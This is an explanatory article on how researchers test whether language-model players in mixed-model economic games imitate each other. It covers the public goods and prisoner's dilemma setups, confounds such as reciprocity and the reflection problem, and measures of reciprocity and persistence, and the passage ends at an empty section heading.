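# Imitation among language-model players in mixed-model games

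## Language models as players in games with several models

A language model is a program that takes a text and produces a continuation of it. Language models underlie assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now also use them as agents, software that acts on someone's behalf, for instance to negotiate or to divide a shared budget, where the result also depends on other agents. To study such situations under controlled conditions, researchers have had language models play games from experimental economics. In some of these experiments, different models play the same game. Each player then sees something of what the others do and may copy them, reciprocate, exploit them or ignore them. A player imitates another when it moves towards the other's choice because it observed that choice.

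### How a model plays

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) play 144 different two-player games against one another, ten rounds each. Most later experiments follow much the same procedure. A program sends each model its own prompt, which contains a few sentences of rules based on the payoffs, a record of the earlier rounds and a question about which option to choose. The program then reads a move from each reply, calculates the points, and adds the moves and points to the record in the next round's prompt.

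Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text, and they do not change during the game. A player learns about its partners only from the record in the prompt, a process researchers call in-context learning. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-player game in which each player got a fresh call every round, with no memory of earlier calls. Round 7 could influence a player in round 8 only because the prompt listed what everyone had paid. The prompt did not include the running total of the shared pool, so a player that needed it had to add up the record itself, and some odd-looking moves may be arithmetic errors.

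The length of the record of past rounds in the prompt also matters. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) studied 100-round games using a three-part prompt that contained the fixed rules, the recent history (five rounds in the printed example) with running counts of each player's choices and points, and the request for a move. With a prompt like that, a betrayal in round 10 appears by round 20 only as part of a running count.

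Sometimes a model's writing shows the adjustment. In a transcript from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a player running on Meta's Llama put $50 into a common pot while the other player put in $20. After reading the result, the model wrote that in another game it would consider a smaller amount, similar to the other player's $20, and then suggested $30 or $40. Such explanations are weak evidence of what produces a move, as Long and Teplica (2025) caution in *The AI in the Mirror*, based on earlier work. The moves themselves are stronger evidence.

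Moves also vary by chance, because a model chooses its continuation partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Huynh and colleagues found that ten repeats of the same condition produced an average of 6.6 different games at their usual temperature and 5.5 at temperature zero, where a model should in principle always give its most likely answer. A difference between two single games is therefore weak evidence about the players.

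In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each model describe a strategy in plain language and translate it into computer code, which then played the game in the model's place. This made groups of up to 256 players practical. The code can react to what other players do, but only through conditions that the model wrote before play began.

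### What a player can see

A player can copy only what is in its prompt. In these games all players move at the same time within a round, so they have no moves to copy in the first round, and two models that open with the same amount must do so for a reason other than imitation. In later rounds, what a player can copy depends on what the experimenter includes in the record of earlier rounds.

Huynh and colleagues showed players everyone's contributions under fixed seat numbers, so a player could follow a particular partner through the whole game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also showed individual contributions, along with what each player earned, but reshuffled the labels every round. Players in their game could therefore copy whoever earned the most in the last round but could not track anyone over time. The three-player game in *Understanding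 LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also kept a record of all actions and payoffs. Seeing payoffs, and not only moves, lets a player copy whatever succeeded.

Other experiments give players only a summary of what the others did. Long and Teplica told each player the total contributed and its own gain. In a two-player game, a player can subtract its own contribution from the total to find its partner's. In their four-player games, the same subtraction gives only the sum of three partners' contributions, so a rise of three points may come from one of them or from all. Willis and colleagues reported how many players had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. Under rules like these, a player can move towards the average or the majority but cannot copy a particular player.

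In some games, players can also exchange messages. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let players post public messages, send private ones, do both or stay silent. They counted a move as cooperative if the player contributed anything. When there was no manager and the same model filled every seat, public messages raised the average share of cooperative moves from 59% to 92%. Private messages alone raised it only to 70%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with them (31.5%) than in silence (55.5%). The experiment had at most five runs per condition and reported no measure of spread, so small differences are weak evidence, but the ones above are large. A player that reads messages can follow other players' announced intentions as well as their moves, and those announcements may be false.

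Finally, the prompt may name the models in the other seats. Long and Teplica told players either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely in the two-player games, that they faced the same model as themselves. This change alone shifted average contributions by up to about four points out of ten. When told they faced the same model, models instructed to serve the common good mostly gave less and models instructed to serve themselves mostly gave more, with Llama 4 Maverick as the exception. The largest average shift was only 1.3 points when the prompts were reworded, did not ask for reasoning and did not remind players of their opponent each round. Seyedin and colleagues found no change when they revealed the model behind every seat, but their groups were already contributing in nearly every round under an elected manager, so cooperation had little room to rise. If an experiment hides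 the names and allows no messages, players can respond only to their partners' recorded moves and results.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The name comes from a story in which two arrested people can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. A player gets T for defecting while the other cooperates, and S for cooperating while the other defects. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. These payoffs are commonly set to 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting then earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. When the same two players meet repeatedly,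 each can also use its next move to reward or punish the other's last move.

The linear public goods game carries this conflict over to larger groups. Every player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, whatever each of them gave. With endowment e, own contribution c, multiplier m and N players, a player earns

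(e − c) + m × (sum of all contributions) / N

Seyedin and colleagues used 5 players, 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Some outcomes of one round are:

| Contributions | Pool after multiplying | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five give 20 | 160 | 32 | – | 160 |
| Four give 20, one gives nothing | 128 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 148 |
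| One gives 20, four give nothing | 32 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 112 |
| Nobody gives | 0 | – | 20 | 100 |

A free-rider is a player who takes a share of the pool without contributing to it. If the other four players contribute everything, a free-rider earns 45.6 instead of the 32 it would earn by doing the same. Each of the other four then earns 25.6 instead of 32.

A best response is the move that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In this game, the best response is always to contribute zero. Each token in the pool grows to 1.6 but returns only 0.32 to its giver, so the giver loses 0.68 per token whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves in which every player is playing a best response, so nobody can gain by changing their move alone. The only equilibrium here is the bottom row of the table, where nobody contributes. A player who gave 20 instead would fall from 20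 to 6.4. The top row, where the group earns the most, is not an equilibrium because any one player could gain 13.6 by contributing nothing. Repeating the game does not change this for players who care only about their own total and know which round is the last. Nobody gives in the last round because no later rounds follow, so giving in the round before cannot encourage anyone to give in the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, however, human groups typically begin by cooperating, and free-riding takes over after several rounds.

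The temptation to keep points depends on group size even when the multiplier stays the same. Long and Teplica also multiplied by 1.6, but with two players, a player who gives away a point gets 0.8 back and loses 0.2. If each of their players gives either all 10 points or none, the possible payoffs are 18, 16, 10 and 8, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, when all seven players share one pool, a player loses about 0.77 of each token given. A model may therefore give less in a group of seven than in a pair just because it loses more of what it gives.

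"Best response" also presupposes that the player's goal is to earn points. Seyedin and colleagues wrote that goal into the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out, and Huynh and colleagues did not state one in their basic prompt. The best response is therefore a benchmark, and whether departing from it counts as a mistake depends on the goal the player was given.

The linear game is useful for studying imitation because a player's best response doesn't depend on what the others do. If a player gives more after its partners gave more, the payoff of that round cannot be the reason, although the player may still hope to keep the others giving later. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, a collective-risk dilemma, the best response does depend on the others. Six players hold 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120,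 everyone loses all remaining money with probability p. Suppose five players pay 2 in every round, for a total of 100. If the sixth player pays the missing 20, it keeps 20 for certain. If it pays nothing, it keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.9, paying nothing leaves it with an average of 4, so the best response is to pay the fair share. At p = 0.1, paying nothing leaves it with an average of 36, so the best response is to pay nothing. If the other five never pay, the sixth cannot reach the target alone, and paying is always a waste. At high risk, then, a player that pays when its partners pay and stops when they don't may look like an imitator even though it is only choosing the best response for itself.

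### Self-play and mixed-model groups

In self-play, the same model fills every seat. This test is common and the simplest to run, but Huynh and colleagues point out that it can fail to distinguish a model that weighs the stakes and its partners from one that follows a fixed rule, because the partners are copies and behave alike. If six copies each pay 2 in every round, the record doesn't show what any of them would do alongside a partner who pays nothing.

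A mixed-model group has two or more different models in its seats, and its composition specifies which models they are and how many seats each has. The number of compositions grows fast, and five models can already fill six seats in 210 ways, ignoring seat order. In one of the larger experiments of this kind, Huynh and colleagues covered the 5 self-play groups and the 50 compositions with exactly two models. Running the two-model groups ten times at each of three risk levels took 1,500 games. Nobody tests every group that might form in practice, so people who deploy agents have to extrapolate from the tested groups.

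It is unclear how well a model's self-play results predict what happens in mixed groups. In the experiment of Seyedin and colleagues, groups made up entirely of Alibaba's Qwen Plus, with messages and without a manager, gave 5.7 of 20 tokens on average. When one Qwen Plus player joined four players running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same conditions, the group average was 19.5. The Qwen player must therefore have given at least 17.5, far more than its self-play record would have suggested. Huynh and colleagues report a case in which both models behaved much as they had in self-play, but the group's result changed. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, but when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30. The Gemini players still paid a fair share up to the end, while the Qwen player still skipped the last payment.

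Does a model's behaviour in one group of players predict its behaviour in another? If models generally keep their habits when they change groups, self-play tests can describe each player, and the outcome of a new mixture can be worked out from the habits of its members. But if models take on the habits of those around them, a score or leaderboard place earned in one group may not hold in the next.

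## What counts as imitation, and what only looks like it

Players in the same group often make similar moves. They may have copied one another, or they may have reached the same move separately, for example because they had similar training or all knew it was the last round. The record of the game can be identical in both cases. The surest way to tell the two cases apart is to change what a player sees.

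### A causal definition

A player imitates a co-player if seeing the co-player's move shifts its own move closer to that move, by more than its own payoff justifies. To test this, an experimenter changes the co-player's move that the player sees, holds everything else fixed and compares the player's next moves. Language models suit this test well because an experimenter can rerun the same round with a different history, which is impossible with people. For example, the experimenter can save the prompt from round 6, change a partner's round 5 contribution in it from 5 tokens to 15, and send both versions to the same model. Since models choose partly at random, the experimenter has to send each version many times and compare the averages.

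In the linear public goods game, the best response is always to give nothing, so it doesn't change when partners change their contributions. In other games the best response depends on the partners' moves, and the experimenter has to subtract the change in the best response from the change in the player's contribution. For example, if partners give 10 more tokens, the best response might rise by 4 and the player's contribution by 7. Payoffs then explain 4 of the 7 extra tokens, and imitation may explain the other 3.

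Take the five-player game from the previous section, with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6. The experimenter fills four seats with scripted partners, co-players that follow a fixed rule instead of running on a model. In one condition they all give 0, in another 10 and in another 20. Four types of player would respond as follows:

| Type of player | Partners give 0 | Partners give 10 | Partners give 20 | Response slope |
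|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 10 | 20 | +1 |
| Payoff-maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed default | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Compensator | 20 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The response slope is how much a player's contribution changes when the others' average contribution rises by one unit. The copier gives 20 more when its partners' average rises by 20, so its slope is +1. A player who gave 5, 10 and 15 as that average rose in steps of 10 would have a slope of +0.5.

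If an observer sees only the group whose partners give 10, the copier, the player with the fixed default and the compensator look the same, because all three give 10. A second group, whose partners give 0, would separate those three, but in that group the copier would look like the payoff-maximiser. Telling all four types apart requires at least two levels of partner contributions.

The slope is zero both for a player who always gives 10 and for one who always gives nothing, so experimenters need to report contributions too. Averaging the slope over several models can also mislead, because a copier and a compensator have an average slope of zero, as do two players who ignore their partners.

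### Responses that resemble imitation

A player that picks its best response can match its partners exactly. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, when the risk is high, the best response is to pay a fair share if the partners do and nothing if they never pay. A copier would do the same in both cases. The two differ only when the partners pay 4 in every round, because the partners then reach the target without help. The best response in that case is to pay nothing, while a copier would pay all 40 units.

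Reciprocity is harder to separate from imitation, because a player who returns generosity also gives more after its partners gave more. But only an imitator would also follow choices that had no effect on it. Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005), in *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, used this difference in an experiment with people. Participants saw their own group's contributions and those of a second group, which did not affect their earnings. If a participant gives more because the second group gave more, reciprocity cannot be the reason, since that group did them no favour. An experimenter could run a similar test on a language model by putting the record of an unrelated game into its prompt. Without such a comparison, a positive slope between a player's contributions and its partners' earlier ones in a public goods game may reflect imitation, reciprocity or both.

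Different models can also act alike because they share a default. In self-play at low and high risk, four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed between 18.4 and 20.9 units on average, close to an equal share of the target. None of these models had seen any of the others play. If two of them played in the same group and each contributed about 20 units, their similarity would not be evidence that either had copied the other. Possible reasons for a shared default include similar training and the rules of the game, since dividing 120 units equally among six players over ten rounds gives 2 units each per round.

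Players may also act alike because they react to the same event. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 per round and then nothing in the last round. Imitation doesn't explain why six copies of it playing together all skipped the last payment, though they looked coordinated. Each had seen its five partners pay 2 round after round, so a copier would have paid 2 again. Qwen skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when the other players' fair shares were already enough, which suggests it was reacting to the round number. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly stopped paying once the pool had reached its target, so players running on these models may stop in the same round without following each other.

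When players can exchange messages, a player may be following what a partner writes rather than copying what it does. If the partner proposes that everyone give 20 and then gives 20 itself, a player who gives 20 in the next round could be doing either. If the partner announces 20 but gives 0, a player persuaded by the message will give 20 in the next round, while a copier will give 0. An experimenter can also tell the two apart by keeping the messages the same and changing only the recorded contributions.

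### The reflection problem

Social scientists have faced the same difficulty with people. The economist Charles Manski called it the reflection problem. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) explained that it arises when a researcher observes how people in a population behave and tries to infer whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) explained the name with the example of someone who sees a person and a mirror image move at almost the same time. The movements alone don't show whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or something else causes both. Watching more people in front of mirrors would not help, because the observer has to know something about optics to tell.

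Some simple algebra shows the problem in a public goods game. Suppose each player gives d + b × (the others' average contribution), where d is what it would give if the others gave nothing and b is its response slope. If the same model fills every seat and b is below 1, the group settles at a contribution c that satisfies c = d + b × c, so

c = d / (1 − b)

Groups of model A might settle at 8 tokens and groups of model B at 16. This could happen because neither model responds to its partners (b = 0) and their defaults are 8 and 16. It could also happen because both respond with a slope of 0.5 and would give 4 and 8 to partners who gave nothing. Both explanations fit the settled contributions perfectly, and more games of the same kind would not favour either. Manski (1991), the working-paper version of the article, contains a general proof that the strength of the social effect in linear models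 cannot be recovered if a person's group fully determines the characteristics that directly affect their behaviour. Self-play is such a case, because the group determines which model sits in every seat.

The order of the rounds does not always show which player is imitating the other. Suppose player A ignores player B's moves and gives 10 in each of the first five rounds and 4 in each of the last five. B gives 0 in the first round and then copies A's contribution from the previous round. In six of the nine rounds after the first, A's contribution equals B's from the previous round. A player that tends to repeat its own contributions can therefore seem to be responding to its partner.

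Huynh and colleagues give a similar warning about their mixed groups. When Grok 4.20 opened with larger payments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 paid less over the whole game. But Grok chose its own opening payments, and the other players' later moves may have changed its behaviour, so the association does not show that the larger openings caused the lower payments.

Manski's working paper lists three sources of evidence on social effects: experiments that randomly assign people to groups of different composition, people's explanations of their own actions, and records of behaviour. A language model's explanation of its move is weak evidence, and records are subject to the reflection problem. Experiments are the best of the three, and they are much cheaper with language models than with people.

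### How the strategy method measures conditional cooperation

Well before language models played games, economists could avoid the reflection problem by using the strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in every situation that might arise. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used a version of this method in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* to find out how common conditional cooperators are, that is, people who give more the more others give.

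The 44 participants, students in Zurich, played a public goods game in groups of four with 20 tokens each. Each token in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Participants first chose an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would give. Then they filled in a table with 21 rows, entering how much they would contribute for each average contribution of the other three from 0 to 20. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the experimenters used the table entry that matched the average of the other three's ordinary contributions. Any row could therefore affect how much real money participants earned, so they had a reason to take all of them seriously.

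This procedure rules out several of the look-alikes. Each participant's table covers all 21 values of the others' average, so it does not depend on which partners the participant happened to get. Participants played only once, so they could not gain by building a reputation or by encouraging others to give later. Giving 0 maximized a participant's own payoff in every row, so own payoff does not explain why a participant would give more as the others' average rose.

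Half of the participants (22) were conditional cooperators, but only four of them matched the others exactly in every row. Most gave somewhat less than the others, and 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Another 13 participants entered 0 in all 21 rows. Six had a hump-shaped pattern, in which contributions rose until the others gave about 10 and then fell. The remaining three fit none of these patterns.

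Later researchers have reduced such a table to one number. For example, *The determinants of trust*, an analysis of large samples from six OECD countries, fits a line to each participant's entries and uses its slope as the measure of conditional cooperation. The response slope for language models is the same kind of number. But a slope can't represent a hump. A table that rises from 0 to 10 and falls back to 0 has a slope of zero, as does the table of someone who never responds. This is a good reason to test partners who give 10, not only those who give 0 or 20.

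The strategy method shows that people respond to what others give, but not why. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) cites another team's experiment in which participants also gave more when computer players gave more. A computer gains nothing from a favour, so reciprocity towards it makes little sense. In the same experiment, 74% of participants got a comprehension question about the game wrong even after passing a quiz on its incentives. Some people who give more when others do may therefore mistakenly believe that matching the others earns them more.

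An experimenter could ask a language model to fill in the same table, but the entries might not predict how the model plays. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked their models whether paying a fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Three of the five models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments in the game stayed almost the same. A safer method is to put each partner contribution into the record of a game and observe the model's next move.

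### A hard case

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a result that looks a lot like imitation. In each of ten rounds, three players each chose whether to put 10 units into a pool or keep them. All three players in a game were the same model, either Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o. In the first rounds, players contributed roughly 40–60% of the time, and the three often chose differently. Cooperation then collapsed while their choices grew more alike. For Mistral Large, the mismatch between the three players' choices was close to zero by round 10.

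Did the players copy one another? Simple arithmetic already accounts for much of the convergence. Suppose three players never look at each other and each contributes with probability q. They all contribute with probability q³ and all keep their units with probability (1 − q)³, so the chance that their choices differ is

1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q)

If three players each contribute independently with a probability of 50%, their choices differ in 75% of rounds. That falls to 27% of rounds when the probability is 10%, and to about 6% when it is 2%. Mismatches therefore become rarer as contributions approach zero, whatever the reason for the decline. Evidence of influence would require players in the same game to match more often than three players taken from separate games at the same round and under the same conditions. Even that would not show whether they were copying, reciprocating or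 reacting to some other event in their shared history.

The players had reasons besides imitation to stop contributing. Their prompt instructed them to maximise their own payoff and gave the current round and the total number of rounds. A player who contributed 10 units lost 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 of them, depending on the multiplier, and cooperation was higher when the loss was smaller. Players who all work out that keeping their units earns more will make the same choice without copying each other. Copying alone could also have led groups to converge on contributing, since a copier follows generous partners too, but the players converged on keeping their units, as their payoffs favoured.

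The prompts also gave players a personality, and this comparison is more informative about copying. When the prompt described the players as selfish, mismatch dropped sharply after the first round and soon came close to zero. These players contributed at most about 2% of the time, so their instructions explain the agreement. When the prompt described the players as cooperative, mismatch stayed much higher and declined only gradually. Three players choosing between two options always produce a majority, so if every player had adopted the previous round's majority choice, all three would have matched from round 2 onwards. Players described as cooperative clearly didn't do this, although a weaker tendency to follow others could have contributed to their gradual convergence.

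A decline in cooperation is not enough to show what individual players are doing. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) studied 616 people in groups of four over nine rounds. In some groups, people saw only what their members had contributed, while in others each person saw only their own earnings. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster in the groups that saw earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin concluded that the decline comes mainly from people learning what earns them more, and that watching others has little effect. Language models may learn differently, but the three-player experiment showed moves and payoffs together, so its results cannot separate the two influences.

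The other experiment compared language models directly with people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed hundreds of players in a network, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. In groups running on Llama 4, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people, but the players responded to their neighbours' previous moves differently from people. The researchers then replaced a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random. In the network where some players had many more neighbours than others, this raised the correlation between the simulated and human cooperation curves from 0.62 to 0.74, even though the random players did not respond to their neighbours at all.

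The falling mismatch is therefore weak evidence of imitation. The three-player experiment had no scripted partners and never hid the history, and without at least one of these controls, we cannot tell how much of the convergence, if any, came from players following each other.

### What a sound test needs

The experimenter, not another model, should determine what the partners do. Huynh and colleagues seated one model with five scripted partners, who all paid 0 every round, all paid 2, all paid 4 or all copied the group. They then calculated the best response to each script by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of the model's ten moves. The copying partners opened with 2 and afterwards paid the allowed amount (0, 2 or 4) closest to the average of the other players' last payments. That average was 1.6 if the model paid 0 and 2.4 if it paid 4, so the copying partners paid 2 every round,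 exactly like the partners scripted to pay 2 whatever the others did. An experimenter can go further and draw the partners' contributions at random each round, so that they don't depend on the round number or the player's earlier moves.

Another condition should hide the partners' moves. If players converge just as quickly without seeing them, copying can't be the reason. Burton-Chellew and Guérin included groups that saw neither contributions nor earnings. Earnings have to be hidden too because a player who knows the rules can use its own to work out the others' average contribution. A language model's prompt would have to leave out both, along with any pool total, but still give the round number.

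Self-play is a baseline for mixed groups if players can communicate the same way in both. If only the mixed groups can exchange messages, a change in behaviour may come from the messages and not from the other model. A condition with no partner is also useful. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight copies of a Qwen3 model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and measured how far their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted. In one of two scenarios, the answers shifted by a total of 1.68 points across five traits, compared with 0.76 for copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. Copies that wrote alone, using the same number of calls, shifted by 1.45. The second scenario gave similar results. Most of the extra shift appeared without any partner, and in both scenarios the remaining difference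 was small enough to be due to chance.

A test for imitation should use a game that rewards something other than copying. In a coordination game, where players earn points only by choosing the same option, matching the others is also the best response. The linear public goods game is better if some partners are generous, because copying them earns a player fewer points than giving nothing. If the partners give nothing, copiers and payoff-maximisers make the same move.

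Finally, the test needs enough separate groups. Players who share a history influence each other, so eight players in one game do not provide eight independent observations. Zheng and colleagues estimate that treating players as independent could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.9. They treat each group as a single observation, as do Huynh and colleagues.

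## Responding to a partner's last move

Few experiments on language models meet all of these requirements, but many record how often a player cooperates after each of its partner's moves. This shows how strongly the player responds, but not why. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the clearest response is tit-for-tat, a strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat could be imitation or reciprocity, since copying a cooperative move also rewards it. But a model whose moves hardly depend on its partner's cannot be imitating or reciprocating much.

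### Reciprocity and persistence

After each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player is in one of four situations. With the player's own move first and the partner's second, these are CC, CD, DC and DD. In CD, for example, the player cooperated and the partner defected. Let p(CD) be the probability that the player cooperates in the round after CD, and likewise for the others. Suppose an experimenter finds these values:

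| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperated** | p(CC) = 0.95 | p(CD) = 0.70 |
| **Player defected** | p(DC) = 0.50 | p(DD) = 0.15 |

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's move. Each row of the table compares the player's cooperation after the two possible moves of the partner, and reciprocity is the average of the two differences:

reciprocity = ½ × [p(CC) − p(CD)] + ½ × [p(DC) − p(DD)] = ½ × (0.25 + 0.35) = 0.30

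Persistence is the effect of the player's own move, which is the average difference within the columns:

persistence = ½ × [p(CC) − p(DC)] + ½ × [p(CD) − p(DD)] = ½ × (0.45 + 0.55) = 0.50

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0, while a player that always repeats its own last move has a reciprocity of 0 and a persistence of 1.

It is tempting to measure reciprocity by comparing only p(CD) and p(DC), the situations in which the two players moved differently. The player in the example cooperates 70% of the time after its partner defected and 50% of the time after its partner cooperated, so it appears to reward defection. But the player's own last move also differs between these two situations. If we subtract reciprocity from persistence, p(CC) and p(DD) cancel out:

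persistence − reciprocity = p(CD) − p(DC) = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

The difference of 0.20 means only that the player follows its own last move more than its partner's. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that researchers often mistake this difference for a measure of reciprocity.

A player with a reciprocity of zero can still be responding to its partner. For example, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. It therefore copies its partner's last move after cooperating and does the opposite of that move after defecting, so the two halves of the reciprocity formula cancel out.

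### Models playing against themselves

Han and colleagues calculated both measures for five models in 10,000 games of ten rounds, all in self-play. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and asked players to keep their penalties low. Two cooperators got a penalty of 2 each and two defectors got 6 each, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner 10. Each player's prompt also told it that it was either cooperative or selfish. All five models followed their own last move more than their partner's:

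| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.095 | 0.749 |

Claude's margin was narrow, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.092. Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, the opposite of what reciprocity or imitation would produce.

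A player can have high persistence without taking its own last move into account. A model that always cooperates when described as selfish and always defects when described as cooperative would have a persistence of 1 across all its games, although it only follows a default in each one. Qwen came close to this pattern. Its cooperation rate was 91 percentage points higher under the selfish description than under the cooperative one when the penalties were very small, and 68 points higher when they were larger. Since the persistence figures combine games with both descriptions, much of Qwen's 0.749 probably reflects two different defaults.

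The size of the numbers in the prompt could also matter more than the partner's last move. The researchers multiplied all penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, which doesn't change the best response. Grok's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91%, and this 64-point range is more than three times the 19-point effect of its partner's last move.

### Generous and extortionate partners

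In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners instead of copies of themselves. Each script set the partner's probability of cooperating after each possible pair of moves. Two scripts were generous and helped sustain mutual cooperation, and two were extortionate and exploited players who kept cooperating. Each model played 50 games against each script.

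A player that responds to its partner should cooperate more with the generous scripts than with the extortionate ones. The three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners on average, but the gap varied widely: 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a DeepSeek model and only 2 for Olmo 3. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were trained to follow instructions but do not reason at length first. They cooperated 3 points less with generous partners on average.

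Jung and colleagues also compared how often a player cooperated after mutual cooperation, p(CC), with how often it cooperated after its partner betrayed it, p(CD). The player had cooperated in both situations, so the difference isolates the effect of the partner's move. Reasoning models cooperated 49 points less after a betrayal, Gemma cooperated 14 points less, and Llama cooperated 28 points more.

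Llama and Gemma failed to adjust to what a partner did over 30 rounds, but they could apparently use a stated reputation. In one-round games with strangers, the prompt gave the stranger's public score, between −5 and +5, and a short history consistent with that score. The two models cooperated 37 points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones.

Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows one way a model can fail to respond to its partner's last move. The model sometimes estimated the probability q that its partner would cooperate, then calculated what each move would earn in the next round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1. Defecting earns more for every value of q, so the estimate has no effect on the choice. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that maximising the payoff of a single round may not bring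 the highest total, the difference in how Qwen treated generous and extortionate partners rose from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. The model could evidently tell its partners apart, but whether it acted on the difference depended on the prompt. The same reminder brought no improvement in the instruction-tuned model.

### Similar outcomes, different responses

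Paired language-model players can also end up making similar choices without reacting much to each other from round to round. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 players running on Llama 3.3 70B with 764 people who had played the same foraging game. The prompts gave the Llama players different attitudes to risk. Players chose one of nine locations, and locations further out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of being caught by a predator. After 120 rounds alone, each player foraged with a partner for 60 rounds. In each of these rounds, both players predicted the other's choice and then made their own. The pair foraged at the midpoint between their choices and shared the result equally.

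The Llama players converged, as people did, with the more cautious partner moving further out and the bolder one pulling back. The researchers then estimated how each player's next step depended on its distance from the partner and on the partner's last step. The coefficient for distance, which is negative when a player closes the gap, was −0.371 for people but only −0.076 for Llama. The coefficient for the partner's last step is negative when a player answers a concession with one of its own, because the two move in opposite directions to meet. It was −0.147 for people and −0.016 for Llama, which is too close to zero to be evidence of reciprocity.

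Rewards may partly explain why the Llama players came together. Cautious Llama players moved more than bold ones, whereas among people the bold moved more, and moving outwards brought larger rewards. Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player gave to its partner's outcome. The average was 0.21 for Llama and 0.34 for people, and 42% of the Llama players had a weight of zero or less. These results come from one model, and the personalities assigned to its players may have made them more rigid.

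Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a similar mismatch in larger groups playing a networked prisoner's dilemma. Of the nine open models they tested, Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation curve. On a grid of 625 players with about four neighbours each, it cooperated in 29% of rounds and people in 37%. The researchers also compared how often players cooperated given their own last move and the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. People's cooperation rate changed roughly linearly with that share, with one line for players who had cooperated and another for those who had defected. Llama 4's rates differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after it had cooperated and 22 points after it had defected. After a defection, its slope also had the opposite sign to people's.

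People in the experiment also varied more than Llama 4 players in how often they cooperated. On the grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among Llama 4 players.

### Evidence that models adapt

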